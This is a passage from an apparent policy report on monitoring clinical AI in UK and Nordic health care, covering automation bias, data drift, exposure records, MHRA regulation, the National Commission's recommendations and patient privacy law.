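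This is weak evidence of a general trend. No reader's own chart crossed its control limit. One reader agreed more over time, another agreed less, and the other two showed no sustained change. The statistical model allowed readers to start at different levels but assumed they all shared the same trend, so the p-value probably overstates the certainty. If the rise was real, working conditions may have contributed. The readers at the second site were senior trainee radiologists who fitted the sessions around their clinical duties, while those at the first were experienced radiographers with time set aside.

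A rise in agreement is not necessarily bad, either. Suppose a reader sees 100 AI results, of which 90 are correct:

| | At first | Later, with well-placed trust | Later, with automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results accepted (of 90) | 70 | 81 | 74 |
| Wrong results accepted (of 10) | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Total accepted | 72 | 83 | 83 |

Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases. FAMOS could not have distinguished the two cases because nobody had established the right answer for each X-ray. A hospital could distinguish them by asking experts to agree on the right answers for a sample of images, including some that the AI is known to get wrong.

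If AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, there is no human opinion to compare with the AI's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British paper, suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has cleared. The sample would have to be large, because if the AI wrongly cleared one X-ray in 500, a radiologist who read 1,000 of them would expect to find two errors. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes using a group of other AI models to check each result from software that looks for bleeding in the brain. This is faster, but models trained on similar images may make the same mistakes.

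### Input drift without a loss of accuracy

Monitoring images is most useful when unusual images lead to worse results, which is not always the case. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a model that looks for tumours in microscope images of tissue. They used a public collection of images from five hospitals. Three had the same make of scanner and served as the reference, while the other two each used a different make.

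| | Hospital with Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from reference images, relative to normal variation | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in accuracy (AUC) | Down by about 0.25 | Up by 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Change in the model's confidence | Down by 0.05 to 0.06 | Up by 0.09 to 0.12 |

The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random tumour image a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An alarm based on this distance would have gone off at both hospitals, with a larger reading at the hospital where the model worked slightly better.

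The distance measures how much the images have changed, but not whether the change affects the features the model relies on. Suppose a model recognises tumours by the shape of the cell nuclei. A scanner that makes every image pinker would change the images a great deal but barely affect the results. One that slightly blurs the nuclei would change the images less, but it could push the scores for tumours and healthy tissue so close together that the model confuses them.

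Guan and Zhou therefore propose monitoring the model's confidence, which they calculate from the probability p that it gives each image of being a tumour:

confidence = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

Confidence is the difference between the two probabilities, so 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.8, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.2. Confidence rose and fell with accuracy, which is promising, but the result comes from only two hospitals. Half of the images at each contained tumours. In ordinary use, a change in that proportion could alter average confidence without any loss of accuracy. A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

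In a larger study, accuracy did fall when researchers detected shifts in the data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, built from the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The detector compared the model's outputs for different groups of patients, so it did not need data on who had died. It found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and again in April 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. After the changes in blood tests, the model's AUC for patients with lung disease fell by 0.12. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage, so a change in doctors' habits may matter more than new laboratory equipment.

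A fall in performance that affects only patients with lung disease could easily go unnoticed in a hospital's overall figures. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also describes this danger. The same paper notes that concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, so input monitoring would miss it.

Missing data may be a better warning sign of declining AI performance than changes in the patient population. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at one large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four became worse at estimating patients' risks. In the system that predicts deterioration on hospital wards, this decline was about eight times as strongly associated with missing inputs as with changes in patient demographics. Staff can count missing inputs as soon as the software runs, whereas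 confirmed outcomes took one day to eight weeks to arrive. The study cannot show that missing data caused the decline, and some of the apparent error may be a feedback effect of staff using the predictions.

Old data can make an AI's predictions misleading. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) studied software that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care patients in Bern, Switzerland. Among patients whose circulation did fail within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest blood test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors order tests when they are worried, so it predicted a lower risk when there was no recent test. The falling score might have reassured a doctor. The developers had checked for this problem before the software went into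 use but found only a small effect, because they had excluded periods when blood results were missing.

### The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance and registry

In March 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists published guidance for NHS radiology and cancer departments on monitoring AI tools. It has four steps: list the tools in use, decide what to monitor, collect the data, and act on any problems. Under the guidance, departments should check whether staff use each tool as intended, whether it processes all the right scans promptly, and whether its findings are accurate. The consultation draft, *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools*, included a more pointed question about whether people reading scans were over-relying on the AI or disregarding it. The final version drops that wording but still recommends tracking how often staff and the AI disagree.

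The guidance includes a model audit of software that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The software first runs in shadow mode, which means that staff cannot see its results. Auditors compare its findings with the radiologists' reports, and an expert settles the disagreements. This shows how many extra cases the AI could have found:

enhanced detection rate = cases found only by the AI / all confirmed cases

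The department repeats the audit once staff can see the results. If disagreement rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, for example, the department should review the cases and watch the tool more closely. Auditors who only want to detect change over time do not need to establish the correct answer in every case, as long as they use the same method each time.

The guidance is practical, but an audit of disagreements cannot find a collapsed lung that both the radiologist and the AI missed. Once shadow mode ends and radiologists can see the AI's output, their reports are no longer an independent check. Disagreement might then fall because of automation bias, and the department could mistake this for an improvement. The guidance leaves each department to decide how often to audit, how many cases to include and when to act, so results from different hospitals may be hard to compare. It does not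 cover note-writing tools.

The Royal College of Radiologists also runs a public *AI registry*, initially funded by the NHS AI Lab, a government-backed programme. The registry, last updated on 30 April 2026, lists approved AI tools in use in UK radiology and cancer departments. A hospital that discovers a fault can look up others with the same product and warn them. Companies and NHS staff supply the information, and the College does not take responsibility for errors or omissions.

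Since October 2024, the law has also required each department to keep its own inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The inventory lists the company, the brand name, the current version, the year of first installation and the year the current version came into use. It contains nothing about individual patients. If a department installed a new version in 2026, the inventory would not show which version was used on a scan in March of that year.

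### What an exposure record should contain

To study harm, analysts need an entry for each use of AI on each patient. The fictional Helen Marsh's mammogram shows what such an exposure record might contain, and how little of it the legal inventory supplies:

| Field | Helen's record | In the department's inventory? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Product and manufacturer | Yes |
| Version | Version 3.1, with a cut-off of 40 | Current version only, no cut-off |
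| Time | 12 March 2024, 10:42 | Years of installation only |
| Output | Score of 22 out of 100, no callback | No |
| Display | Radiologist saw the score after her own reading | No |
| Action | Radiologist agreed, no callback | No |

The record would also need Helen's NHS number, an identifier for the scan, and the make and software version of the mammography machine. The cut-off matters because a service can change it without changing the software, as the researchers did during the London test of Google's AI.

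The record needs a separate field for whether the result was displayed, because software often runs without anyone looking at the result. In the LungIMPACT trial, for example, a record showing only that the AI had run would not have distinguished days with alerts from days without them. Cook and colleagues found that counting runs overstated how much radiologists used the Mayo Clinic's algorithms, because some algorithms ran automatically on every suitable scan. Counting clicks understated use, because radiologists could view and use a result without clicking. Counting mentions in radiology reports also missed some uses.

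If the radiologist gives an opinion before seeing the AI's score, analysts can see whether she then changes her mind. Otherwise, they cannot easily separate her judgement from the software's influence.

Noori and colleagues designed MedLog, a general format for recording the use of clinical AI. It has nine fields: a header with the time and an event number, the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's intermediate steps, the outputs, the outcomes, and feedback from users. The record opens when the software starts, so it includes failed runs. The hospital can add a diagnosis months later under the same event number. MedLog stores only references to large files such as scans. It has no separate field for whether a clinician saw the output, so a national system would need to add one.

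The researchers tested MedLog in four hospital systems. In New York, it logged software that predicts missed appointments, producing 2.9 million records on 791,319 patients in eight months. In Bern, 16.5% of the intensive care software's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, so the hospital stopped sending alarms during that hour. These tests show that detailed logging is possible at different scales, although none covered a whole country.

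### What NHS and Nordic records hold

Noori and colleagues report that no widely adopted standard exists for recording each use of AI in patient care. Electronic health records keep audit logs of staff activity, but these logs do not capture the use of AI models.

The NHS and Nordic studies of AI in routine care are consistent with this, since none of them drew on a national record with all six fields. The Copenhagen programme's AI scores cover one region, the English stroke study had patient-level data on AI use from only 26 hospitals, and the first large study of DERM relied on the manufacturer's data. Some national databases may hold one or two of the fields, but these studies suggest analysts still have to piece together exposure data from local and commercial sources.

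England could require hospitals to report the six AI fields to a national registry, as it already does with details of higher-risk implants. The software could fill in the first four automatically, so hospitals would only have to record what staff saw and did.

### From a fast signal to patients' outcomes

Exposure records would let a health service use quick checks to decide where slower ones are needed. Suppose a screening service sees 2,000 women a week and its AI normally flags 6% of them, or 120. After an update to the mammography machines, it flags only 90. Chance alone would seldom move the weekly count by more than about 20, so staff should notice the drop within a week or two. They would then need a slower check to find out whether the AI was missing cancers or raising fewer false alarms.

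| When | What the service does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks | Compares the share of women flagged before and after the update | Whether the AI's output has changed |
| Within a month | Asks radiologists to re-read mammograms that scored just below the cut-off | Whether the AI is missing visible cancers |
| After one to three years | Matches NHS numbers with the cancer registry | Whether more of the women developed interval cancers |

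If re-reading revealed missed cancers, the service could use the exposure records to find the affected women and call them back long before the registry showed any increase. One service would probably have too few interval cancers for the final comparison, but a national team could combine every service that had installed the same update. Because the team would know the date of the change and which women to compare, it could test that one question at the ordinary standard of evidence, without the stricter limits that a search across hundreds of charts requires.

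The outcome data would show which quick signals deserve attention. If past changes in image appearance had rarely led to more missed cancers, but changes in the share of women flagged often had, the service could make the image alarm less sensitive and the flagging alarm more sensitive. It would still need to check outcomes regularly, even when no alarm had sounded, because concept drift might not trigger either one.

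This monitoring depends on keeping records long enough. Doctors diagnosed Helen's cancer 20 months after her mammogram. Under the 30-day limit in the FAMOS study, the platform would have deleted the raw data on her scan about 19 months earlier. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping bulky technical details for a short time and summaries for longer. For breast screening in England, the six basic fields would have to last for at least the three years between screens, plus the time the cancer registry takes to complete its data.

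## Surveys of current monitoring and the UK's plans for change

Quick checks and exposure records help patients only if someone has the duty and the time to act on them. In the UK, manufacturers have most of the legal duty to monitor clinical AI, but hospitals hold most of the data. A national commission reviewed this arrangement in 2025 and 2026 and recommended continuous monitoring. Ministers have accepted all of its recommendations but have not yet turned most of them into rules.

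### Duties already in force

The surveillance regulations of June 2025 cover medical devices in Great Britain, including software that counts as a device. Manufacturers must have a surveillance system, write a plan and follow it. They must report serious incidents to the MHRA, investigate them and report their conclusions. If a product needs a safety correction, they must make the correction and notify affected customers.

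The MHRA also lists a duty for manufacturers to report a significant increase in incidents that do not need individual reports, which could help with ordinary errors. Suppose 50 hospitals use a cancer detector, each sees 100 cancers a year, and the tool misses 10% of them, as its manufacturer has disclosed. If an update raises the miss rate to 13%, the total missed each year rises from 500 to 650. A single hospital would not notice the change, but chance alone would seldom move the total by more than about 40. The manufacturer could spot the increase only if it treated missed cancers as incidents and the hospitals told it about them.

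Organisations that adopt a tool, such as hospitals, are also responsible for assessing the effect of any update or new feature, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, an NHS guidance site. In England and Wales, the safety standard DCB0160 makes such monitoring a legal requirement. The service adds that a tool's performance is more likely to decline if its developer no longer supports it. If the developer has gone out of business, the hospital may be the only organisation in a position to notice the decline.

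It is hard to say how many hospitals monitor clinical AI after deployment. In a survey of American hospitals, 58.1% monitored AI after implementation in 2024, but that percentage could include both hospitals that only count scans and hospitals that follow patients to a diagnosis. The main recent British exercise asked for opinions and did not count the hospitals that monitor AI.

### The call for evidence

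In September 2025 the MHRA set up an outside group to advise it, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist in Birmingham, chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, was deputy chair. Between December 2025 and February 2026 the MHRA invited anyone interested to send in their views. It received 761 responses, about two-thirds of them from individuals.

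The MHRA (2026) published the results for patients and the public, health professionals, health care providers and industry. Most of the overall figures come from *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, published by the health technology news site HTN.

| Area of the current rules | All respondents who thought it insufficient | Range across groups |
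|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance standards | 73% | 58% to 81% |
| Transparency | 71% | 54% to 83% |
| Post-market surveillance | 65% | 61% to 68% |
| Data governance and privacy | 61% | 37% to 82% |
| Clinical evidence | 61% | 57% to 65% |

The groups agreed unusually closely about surveillance, though it was not the most criticised area. A clear majority of every group was dissatisfied with the rules on surveillance, and even in industry only 23% thought them sufficient. On privacy, by contrast, 82% of patients and the public thought the rules insufficient, compared with 37% of industry respondents.

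These figures do not show what the public or the NHS workforce as a whole thinks, because respondents chose to take part and could skip any question. Some respondents could also gain work from stricter monitoring rules, including Newton's Tree, which makes the platform in the FAMOS study, and the consultancy Hardian Health.

The word "insufficient" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the rules are too weak, unclear or badly suited to software. In the same survey, 65% of industry respondents said that the framework as a whole restricted innovation, so some of those who criticised the surveillance rules may have wanted different duties, not just more of them.

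Some health professionals' written answers showed that they did not know Yellow Card already accepts reports about medical devices, including those that use AI. The MHRA does not say how many. One professional asked for a central system that "mirrors the MHRA Yellow Card system" to collect reports of misdiagnoses, wrong treatment advice and hallucinations (false statements made up by AI), though Yellow Card could already take many of these reports.

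Other respondents wanted a new national system for AI incidents, with guidance on what to report. AI reports are difficult to find in the current databases, and a separate system would make them easier to find. But doctors who don't know that Yellow Card covers software may not hear of a second scheme either. Professionals also blamed heavy workloads for the underreporting of safety incidents in general.

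One public body asked for continuous evaluation that includes false negatives, the cases a tool wrongly clears. Counting these requires later diagnoses or a second check of the cleared cases. Other respondents insisted that surveillance should not give manufacturers inappropriate access to confidential patient data. An NHS team could meet both demands by linking the records and sending the manufacturer only totals, much as American health plans return small tables of counts to the Vaccine Safety Datalink.

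### Planned software changes and the AI Airlock

Developers may want to update an AI tool several times a year, but a significant change can require a new assessment. Since 2024 the MHRA has been testing a faster route in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where companies and regulators try out possible rules under supervision. The route depends on a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* explains that the company can then make certain updates without a full reassessment if they stay within the agreed scope. The MHRA supports these plans, but the UK's main device regulations, from 2002, do not yet provide for them.

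Suppose a company wants to retrain its mammography AI because the software misses too many cancers on one make of machine, as happened in the Swiss study. Its plan might contain:

- **Permitted change:** new model weights and a new cut-off for that make of machine.
- **Test:** 5,000 stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known.
- **Limits:** at least as many cancers found as before, with no more than 7% of women flagged.
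- **Response to failure:** a return to the old version within a day.

If the retrained software passed, the company could release it. The company would need a new assessment if it also wanted the software to predict a woman's future risk of cancer, because that is a different use.

Limits like these are fairly easy to set for software that gives each scan a score, but harder for a language model that writes text, because a summary can leave out the most important fact even when every sentence in it is correct. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes an AI Airlock exercise that applied new regulatory ideas to a tool of this kind to explore how the rules could allow faster and more frequent updates.

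The sandbox's second phase attracted 51 applications. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* describes three problems that the pilot had left unresolved: how to define the purpose of a tool whose functions keep growing, how to combine change plans with surveillance, and how to evaluate AI in laboratory tests. A main conclusion was that AI devices benefit from a lifecycle approach, in which oversight continues after approval. Much of the programme's work takes place in scenario-based workshops, which can reveal gaps in a plan but cannot show whether it would catch a fault that was harming patients.

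Change plans would also make outcome studies harder. In the breast screening example, a national programme needed about three years and two months to find out whether AI had raised interval cancers by 25%. If the manufacturer updated the software every three months, the hospitals would have received about twelve new versions by then.

Making surveillance part of the plan could limit the problem. The Commission's members discussed this in March 2026 and agreed that they needed to consider it, according to the MHRA's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026). A plan could, for example, require exposure records, a comparison of the share of women flagged before and after each update, and a staggered release.

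The third phase opened for applications on 6 October 2026. It focuses on post-market surveillance and the safe management of AI devices throughout their lives, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The phase would be most useful if it included live hospitals and deliberate faults, which the FAMOS study lacked.

### The Commission's recommendations

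The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September, sets out the Commission's 44 recommendations. They followed a year of research with more than 12,000 people, including workshops where members of the public discussed AI regulation in depth. According to HTN's summary, the central argument is that the current rules suit unchanging products that a regulator can assess at a single point in time. AI tools can change quickly, and their performance depends on the data, staff and organisation around them.

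The clearest proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to British learner drivers' L-plates. A new model would first go into use under close supervision and tight restrictions. If it proved safe and effective in practice, the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation. The Commission also wants faster warnings about possible safety problems, according to AJ Bell's *Tougher UK penalties proposed for AI health firms over safety breaches*. The table lists the proposals most relevant to monitoring and the further information analysts would need to measure harm.

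| Area | Commission's proposal | Also needed to measure harm |
|---|---|---|
| Performance reporting | More regular reports on AI devices, and a process for manufacturers to report declining performance and new risks | Confirmed diagnoses, including for patients the AI cleared |
| Information sharing | Better sharing of safety information, with earlier warnings to hospitals and the public | A list of the product and version in use at each hospital |
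| Yellow Card | Improvements to the scheme, and a separate public search for safety information on each device | The number of patients on whom each tool was used |
| Staged authorisation | Supervised early use, with further evidence before full approval | A fair comparison with patients treated without the tool |

Regular performance reports would fill an obvious gap, but their value depends on how the rules define "performance". If companies are required to report only figures they already have, such as the number of scans flagged, the reports could look reassuring while the tool became less accurate.

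Neither the MHRA's announcement nor HTN's account mentions a duty to record each use of AI on each patient or to link those uses to later outcomes. The MHRA's *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes* show that the commissioners had earlier discussed access to patient and safety data and hospitals' ability to monitor tools. But "continuous, real-world monitoring" could still mean checking only the software's outputs, which can miss concept drift.

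The Commission wants the public search to build on the MHRA's online profiles of suspected drug reactions and to include adverse incidents, which would let patients look up a particular product. But a company that reports incidents diligently would appear to have a more dangerous tool than one that reports none, unless the page also showed how widely hospitals used each product.

Staged authorisation could produce much better evidence, because the NHS would monitor a tool closely from its first day of use. However, HTN reports that early use might take place in partnership with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. Their results could be misleading, because a tool that worked well at the best-prepared hospitals might do worse elsewhere. The MHRA would therefore need evidence from some ordinary hospitals before it authorised wider use.

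Other proposals concern responsibility. Contracts between manufacturers and health care providers would set out the safety measures each side promises to take. Health departments would produce a toolkit to help organisations judge whether they are ready, and the MHRA would be able to fine manufacturers that broke the law. Hospitals could conveniently use the contracts to require exposure records, since they have the most bargaining power before they buy.

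### The government's response and the draft law

Ministers accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the first dates:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| By December 2026 | MHRA's draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices |
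| 2027 | Consultation on which AI products count as devices and how to classify their risk |
| By spring 2027 | Full plan with a timetable and responsibilities for every recommendation |

No draft of the guidance on changes appeared to be public by 5 December 2026. The government has also committed to less on some of the recommendations it accepted than on others. For staged authorisation, it has so far promised only to explore possible routes, so it is unclear when or whether the first tool will use one. The plan due in spring 2027 should make it clearer who will pay for the monitoring.

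Separately, the MHRA had already published draft amendments to the device regulations in May 2026. *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes a provision for software change plans. Once an Approved Body had approved a plan, the manufacturer could make the changes in it without full recertification. The firm expected ministers to adopt the amendments in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027, if Parliament agreed.

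Another law firm, DAC Beachcroft, instead wrote that the draft left the provisions on software unchanged, presumably because the MHRA was waiting for the Commission. Latham & Watkins seems more likely to be right on that point, because it describes specifically how the plans would work. DAC Beachcroft may have meant other provisions, such as the definition and classification of software.

The amendments would also bring British rules closer to those of the European Union by tightening evidence requirements and updating risk classes, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026). Denmark, Sweden and Finland apply the EU's Medical Device Regulation as EU members, and Norway and Iceland apply it through the European Economic Area. The regulation already requires manufacturers to plan their surveillance and to report serious incidents and worrying trends,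 much as Great Britain has done since June 2025. The EU's AI Act will add further duties concerning incidents.

Device law therefore does little to explain why the Nordic countries have some of the best evidence on AI in screening. The Copenhagen researchers could follow women for two years because the region's screening programme had kept the AI scores and could match them with later diagnoses. Adopting all of Europe's device rules would not guarantee the British government such data.

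### Proportionate duties and clinicians' time

Manufacturers generally accept that AI needs continuing checks but want the amount of checking to depend on the risk. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, argues for close and continuous oversight of high-risk tools and lighter duties for low-risk ones. A small company that had to pay to follow up every patient might never bring a useful, fairly harmless product to market.

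ABHI, which represents makers of medical devices, points out that enforcement has traditionally dealt with tangible failures, whereas software usually causes harm indirectly, for example through misleading results or users who trust it too much. It says regulators therefore need to monitor performance rather than wait for "smoking gun" events. It also wants credible enforcement that matches the risk, and notes that enforcement has been especially hard to see for products whose makers declare their own compliance.

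The difficulty with a risk-based system is deciding which tools are low-risk. The risk to each patient is only part of the answer, because a fairly safe tool can do more harm in total if many more people use it. Take two imaginary products:

| | Patients a year | Seriously harmed | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan triage tool | 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50 |
| Note-writing tool | 50 million | 1 in 100,000 | 500 |

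The triage tool is 50 times as dangerous for each patient, but the note-writing tool harms ten times as many people. A sensible system would count both the risk to each patient and the number of patients, and would allow for mistakes in the original classification. HTN reports that the Commission is concerned that many AI products are sold in the lowest risk class on their makers' own declaration, and that this leaves regulators knowing little about their risks and benefits.

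Lighter duties for manufacturers can also mean more work for hospitals. The Commission warned against leaving front-line staff to carry "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support. Suppose an NHS trust uses 15 AI tools and audits 200 cases for each of them twice a year. At three minutes a case, the audits would take 300 hours, or about eight working weeks for one person, not including time spent investigating disagreements. Radiologists would have to do much of this work in time they could spend reporting scans.

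A national team could audit each widely used product on cases from many hospitals, so that trusts would not each have to repeat the work. This is one of the stronger practical arguments for using a national health system. Trusts would still need to check how each tool worked with their own scanners, but software could automate some of these checks.

Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, said when the report came out that "the real test" would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed. An industry respondent to the call for evidence similarly said that surveillance depends on trained safety staff who can interpret a warning in context.

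### Note-writing tools outside the device rules

Some of the most widely used clinical AI may not be subject to these duties. HTN reports that under MHRA guidance, a product is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters, or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. Other note-writing products count as devices. The surveillance regulations of June 2025 do not apply to products that are not devices, so their makers have no duty under those regulations to write a surveillance plan or report a serious incident. The MHRA advises users to consider carefully what they need for safe deployment, which leaves hospitals and GP practices to do most of the work of making deployment safe.

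The exemption is reasonable for a tool that saves typing if clinicians correct its every mistake, but less so if tired clinicians approve notes without reading them closely. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy could lead to a dangerous prescription months later, and nobody would have a reason to trace it to the summary. The MHRA could reconsider the boundary during the 2027 consultation on which products count as devices.

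A note-writing tool that suggested a wrong clinical code could also distort any risk score that another product calculates from the patient's record, much as coding faults distorted QRISK2 scores.

Even accurate suggestions could mislead analysts. Suppose GPs have recorded an irregular heartbeat in 2.0% of their patients, and a new note-writing tool reminds them to code cases they used to mention only in free text. The figure rises to 2.4%, an apparent increase of 20%, although no more people are ill. An analyst monitoring a drug introduced in the same year might blame the drug. To avoid this mistake, the analyst would need to know when each practice began using the tool, even if the law does not treat it as a medical device.

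## Privacy law, consent and public trust

To find out whether AI contributed to the late diagnosis of Helen Marsh, the invented screening patient, an analyst has to link the AI's result to her cancer registry entry. English law permits this by several routes, and the right one depends mainly on the analyst's purpose and on whether the data identify her.

### Data protection and confidentiality

The analyst has to satisfy two bodies of law. The first is data protection law, mainly the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR). It requires a lawful basis for using personal data and a further condition for using health data. NHS bodies usually rely on their public duties as the lawful basis, not on consent. One of the conditions for health data expressly mentions the safety of medical devices, so data protection law seldom prevents AI monitoring. It does require the NHS to tell patients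 how it uses their data and to use no more than it needs.

The duty of confidentiality comes from court judgments and is often harder to satisfy. Helen's GP can send her details to a hospital that will treat her because her consent is implied. This implied consent does not extend to a national team comparing AI products. The team could ask each woman for permission, but a study of interval cancers might need 141,000 women in each group, and those who replied would probably differ from those who did not.

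Section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 and the Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002 allow officials to set aside the duty of confidentiality for a particular medical purpose. Applicants must explain why consent is impractical and why anonymous data would not be enough. The independent Confidentiality Advisory Group reviews each application. The Health Research Authority (HRA) then decides on research applications, and the health secretary decides on others, such as those for audits.

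The 2002 regulations also give general permission for work on risks to public health. They list adverse reactions to vaccines and medicines, but not harm from medical devices or software. A dangerous AI tool might count among the regulations' "other risks to public health", but an explicit mention would remove the doubt. The government may reform the regulations anyway to speed up access for research, according to *The Single Patient Record* (2026), a briefing from Understanding Patient Data, which explains the use of health data to the public.

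Ministers can also direct NHS England to collect the data. Hospitals must then supply it, as they do for the national implant registry. A registry of AI use could rely on the same power.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 extends binding information standards to companies that supply IT to health and care services. Ministers could use such a standard to make AI products record their version, cut-off and output in a common format. The Act is less useful for linking records, because it did not create a general right to do so. It also confirms that commercial work can count as scientific research under data protection law, although a public health study counts only if it is in the public interest. This may help a manufacturer that wants to use health data to develop a product, but the manufacturer would still have to satisfy the duty of confidentiality.

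### Care, audit, surveillance or research

| Purpose | Example | Usual basis for using identifiable records | National opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | A service calls a woman back after finding an AI error | Implied consent | Does not apply |
| Audit | A national team compares missed cancers across hospitals | Consent or the health secretary's approval | Usually applies |
| Public health surveillance | An agency looks for a national rise in interval cancers | The 2002 regulations or a ministerial direction | May apply, depending on the legal basis |
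| Research | A trial compares two versions of the software | Consent or HRA approval, plus ethics review | Applies unless the patient has consented |

The boundary between audit and research is not always clear. A radiologist who checks the AI's results against her own patients' biopsies is doing an audit, and normally needs no outside approval to see their records. If she randomly chose which weeks to use a new version of the AI, and wanted the result to guide other hospitals, the project would probably be research. It would need ethics review, which takes time, even though she might be looking at the same records.

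This gives hospitals a reason to call a project an audit when they can. It could also discourage them from randomising updates, although randomisation would give better evidence. The HRA (2026) told the national commission on AI regulation that organisations needed more clarity about when AI work counts as research. Its chief executive, Matt Westmore, described the boundaries between research, innovation and care as "increasingly blurred".

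### How the opt-out works

Since May 2018, patients in England have been able to opt out of having their confidential information used for research and planning. The UK Health Security Agency's *Approval standards and guidelines* (2025) apply this opt-out to the agency's releases of confidential data for audit, service evaluation, research and surveillance. The opt-out does not apply if the patient has consented to the project, the data are sufficiently de-personalised, or the health secretary has granted an exemption.

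Before releasing data, the agency sends the patients' NHS numbers to a central service, which returns the list without anyone who has opted out. The agency must supply the data within 20 days or check the list again. Under guidance from NHS Digital, which used to run the NHS's central data services, the release excludes an opted-out patient's entire record. The recipient learns how many patients are missing, but not who they are.

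Patients can also register a "type 1" opt-out with their GP, which stops the practice from sharing their information for anything except direct care (NHS Digital, *Care Information Choices*). GP practices also control their own records and can decline to join research databases. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Medical Records*, a parliamentary answer, that 2,428 of the UK's 7,660 practices had asked to contribute to the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a large database of GP records. A study that used only this database would miss most patients' first visits to a GP with symptoms, including Helen's if her practice did not take part.

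### Finland, Denmark and the European Health Data Space

Finland has a single law for these questions, the Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data, which took effect in May 2019. Secondary use means any use beyond the patient's own care. A national authority, Findata, can issue one permit for data from several organisations, so a researcher does not have to negotiate with each hospital. Patients do not have to consent. Analysts work in approved secure environments and may take away only anonymous results. Finnish researchers have complained about the fees and delays.

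Denmark has no single authority of this kind, but researchers there can generally use national registers without patients' consent or ethics committee approval. Patients have no general opt-out from such studies. Afterwards, the data may normally be used only for research and statistics, which protects patients but can complicate monitoring. For example, a researcher who finds that an AI tool has missed a tumour needs a separate legal basis to go back to that patient.

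The European Health Data Space will bring parts of the Finnish system to the whole EU. The regulation took effect in March 2025, and most of its rules on secondary use apply from March 2029. Rules for some kinds of data, such as genetic data, follow in March 2031. Organisations that hold health data will have to make the data available to applicants with a permit, who will analyse it in a secure environment. Permitted purposes include ensuring the safety of medical devices and testing AI. The regulation bans using the data for advertising or setting insurance premiums.

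Europeans will be able to opt out, but countries may override the opt-out for certain public bodies doing important work in the public interest. The regulation also lets analysts report significant findings about a patient's health so that they can reach the patient. The regulation will not fix missing exposure data, because hospitals cannot share records they never made. The UK is outside the scheme.

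### Three failures that cost trust

In 2013, NHS England planned to extract GP records from across the country and link them to hospital data under a programme called care.data. It sent households a leaflet that did not mention the programme's name or include an opt-out form. Many people did not remember receiving it. Officials paused the programme in February 2014 and abandoned it in 2016.

They tried again in May 2021 with General Practice Data for Planning and Research. Patients had about six weeks to opt out before collection was due to begin on 1 July. Kelly reports in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out* that more than 107,000 people opted out in May and nearly 1.3 million in June. The government postponed the collection until September, then dropped the start date. Understanding Patient Data cites both programmes as evidence that a lawful reform can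 fail if people feel poorly informed or shut out.

The third failure did break the law. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google's AI company DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was testing Streams, an app that used a standard NHS formula, not machine learning, to warn doctors about sudden kidney damage. The trust argued that the transfer was for direct care. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with data protection law. DeepMind had used the records for safety testing, which patients would not reasonably have expected.

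The Royal Free case is particularly relevant to AI monitoring because the trust had a genuine safety purpose. Doctors should test a warning system before they depend on it, but the need for testing did not justify handing over so many identifiable records without telling the patients.

### The new data platforms

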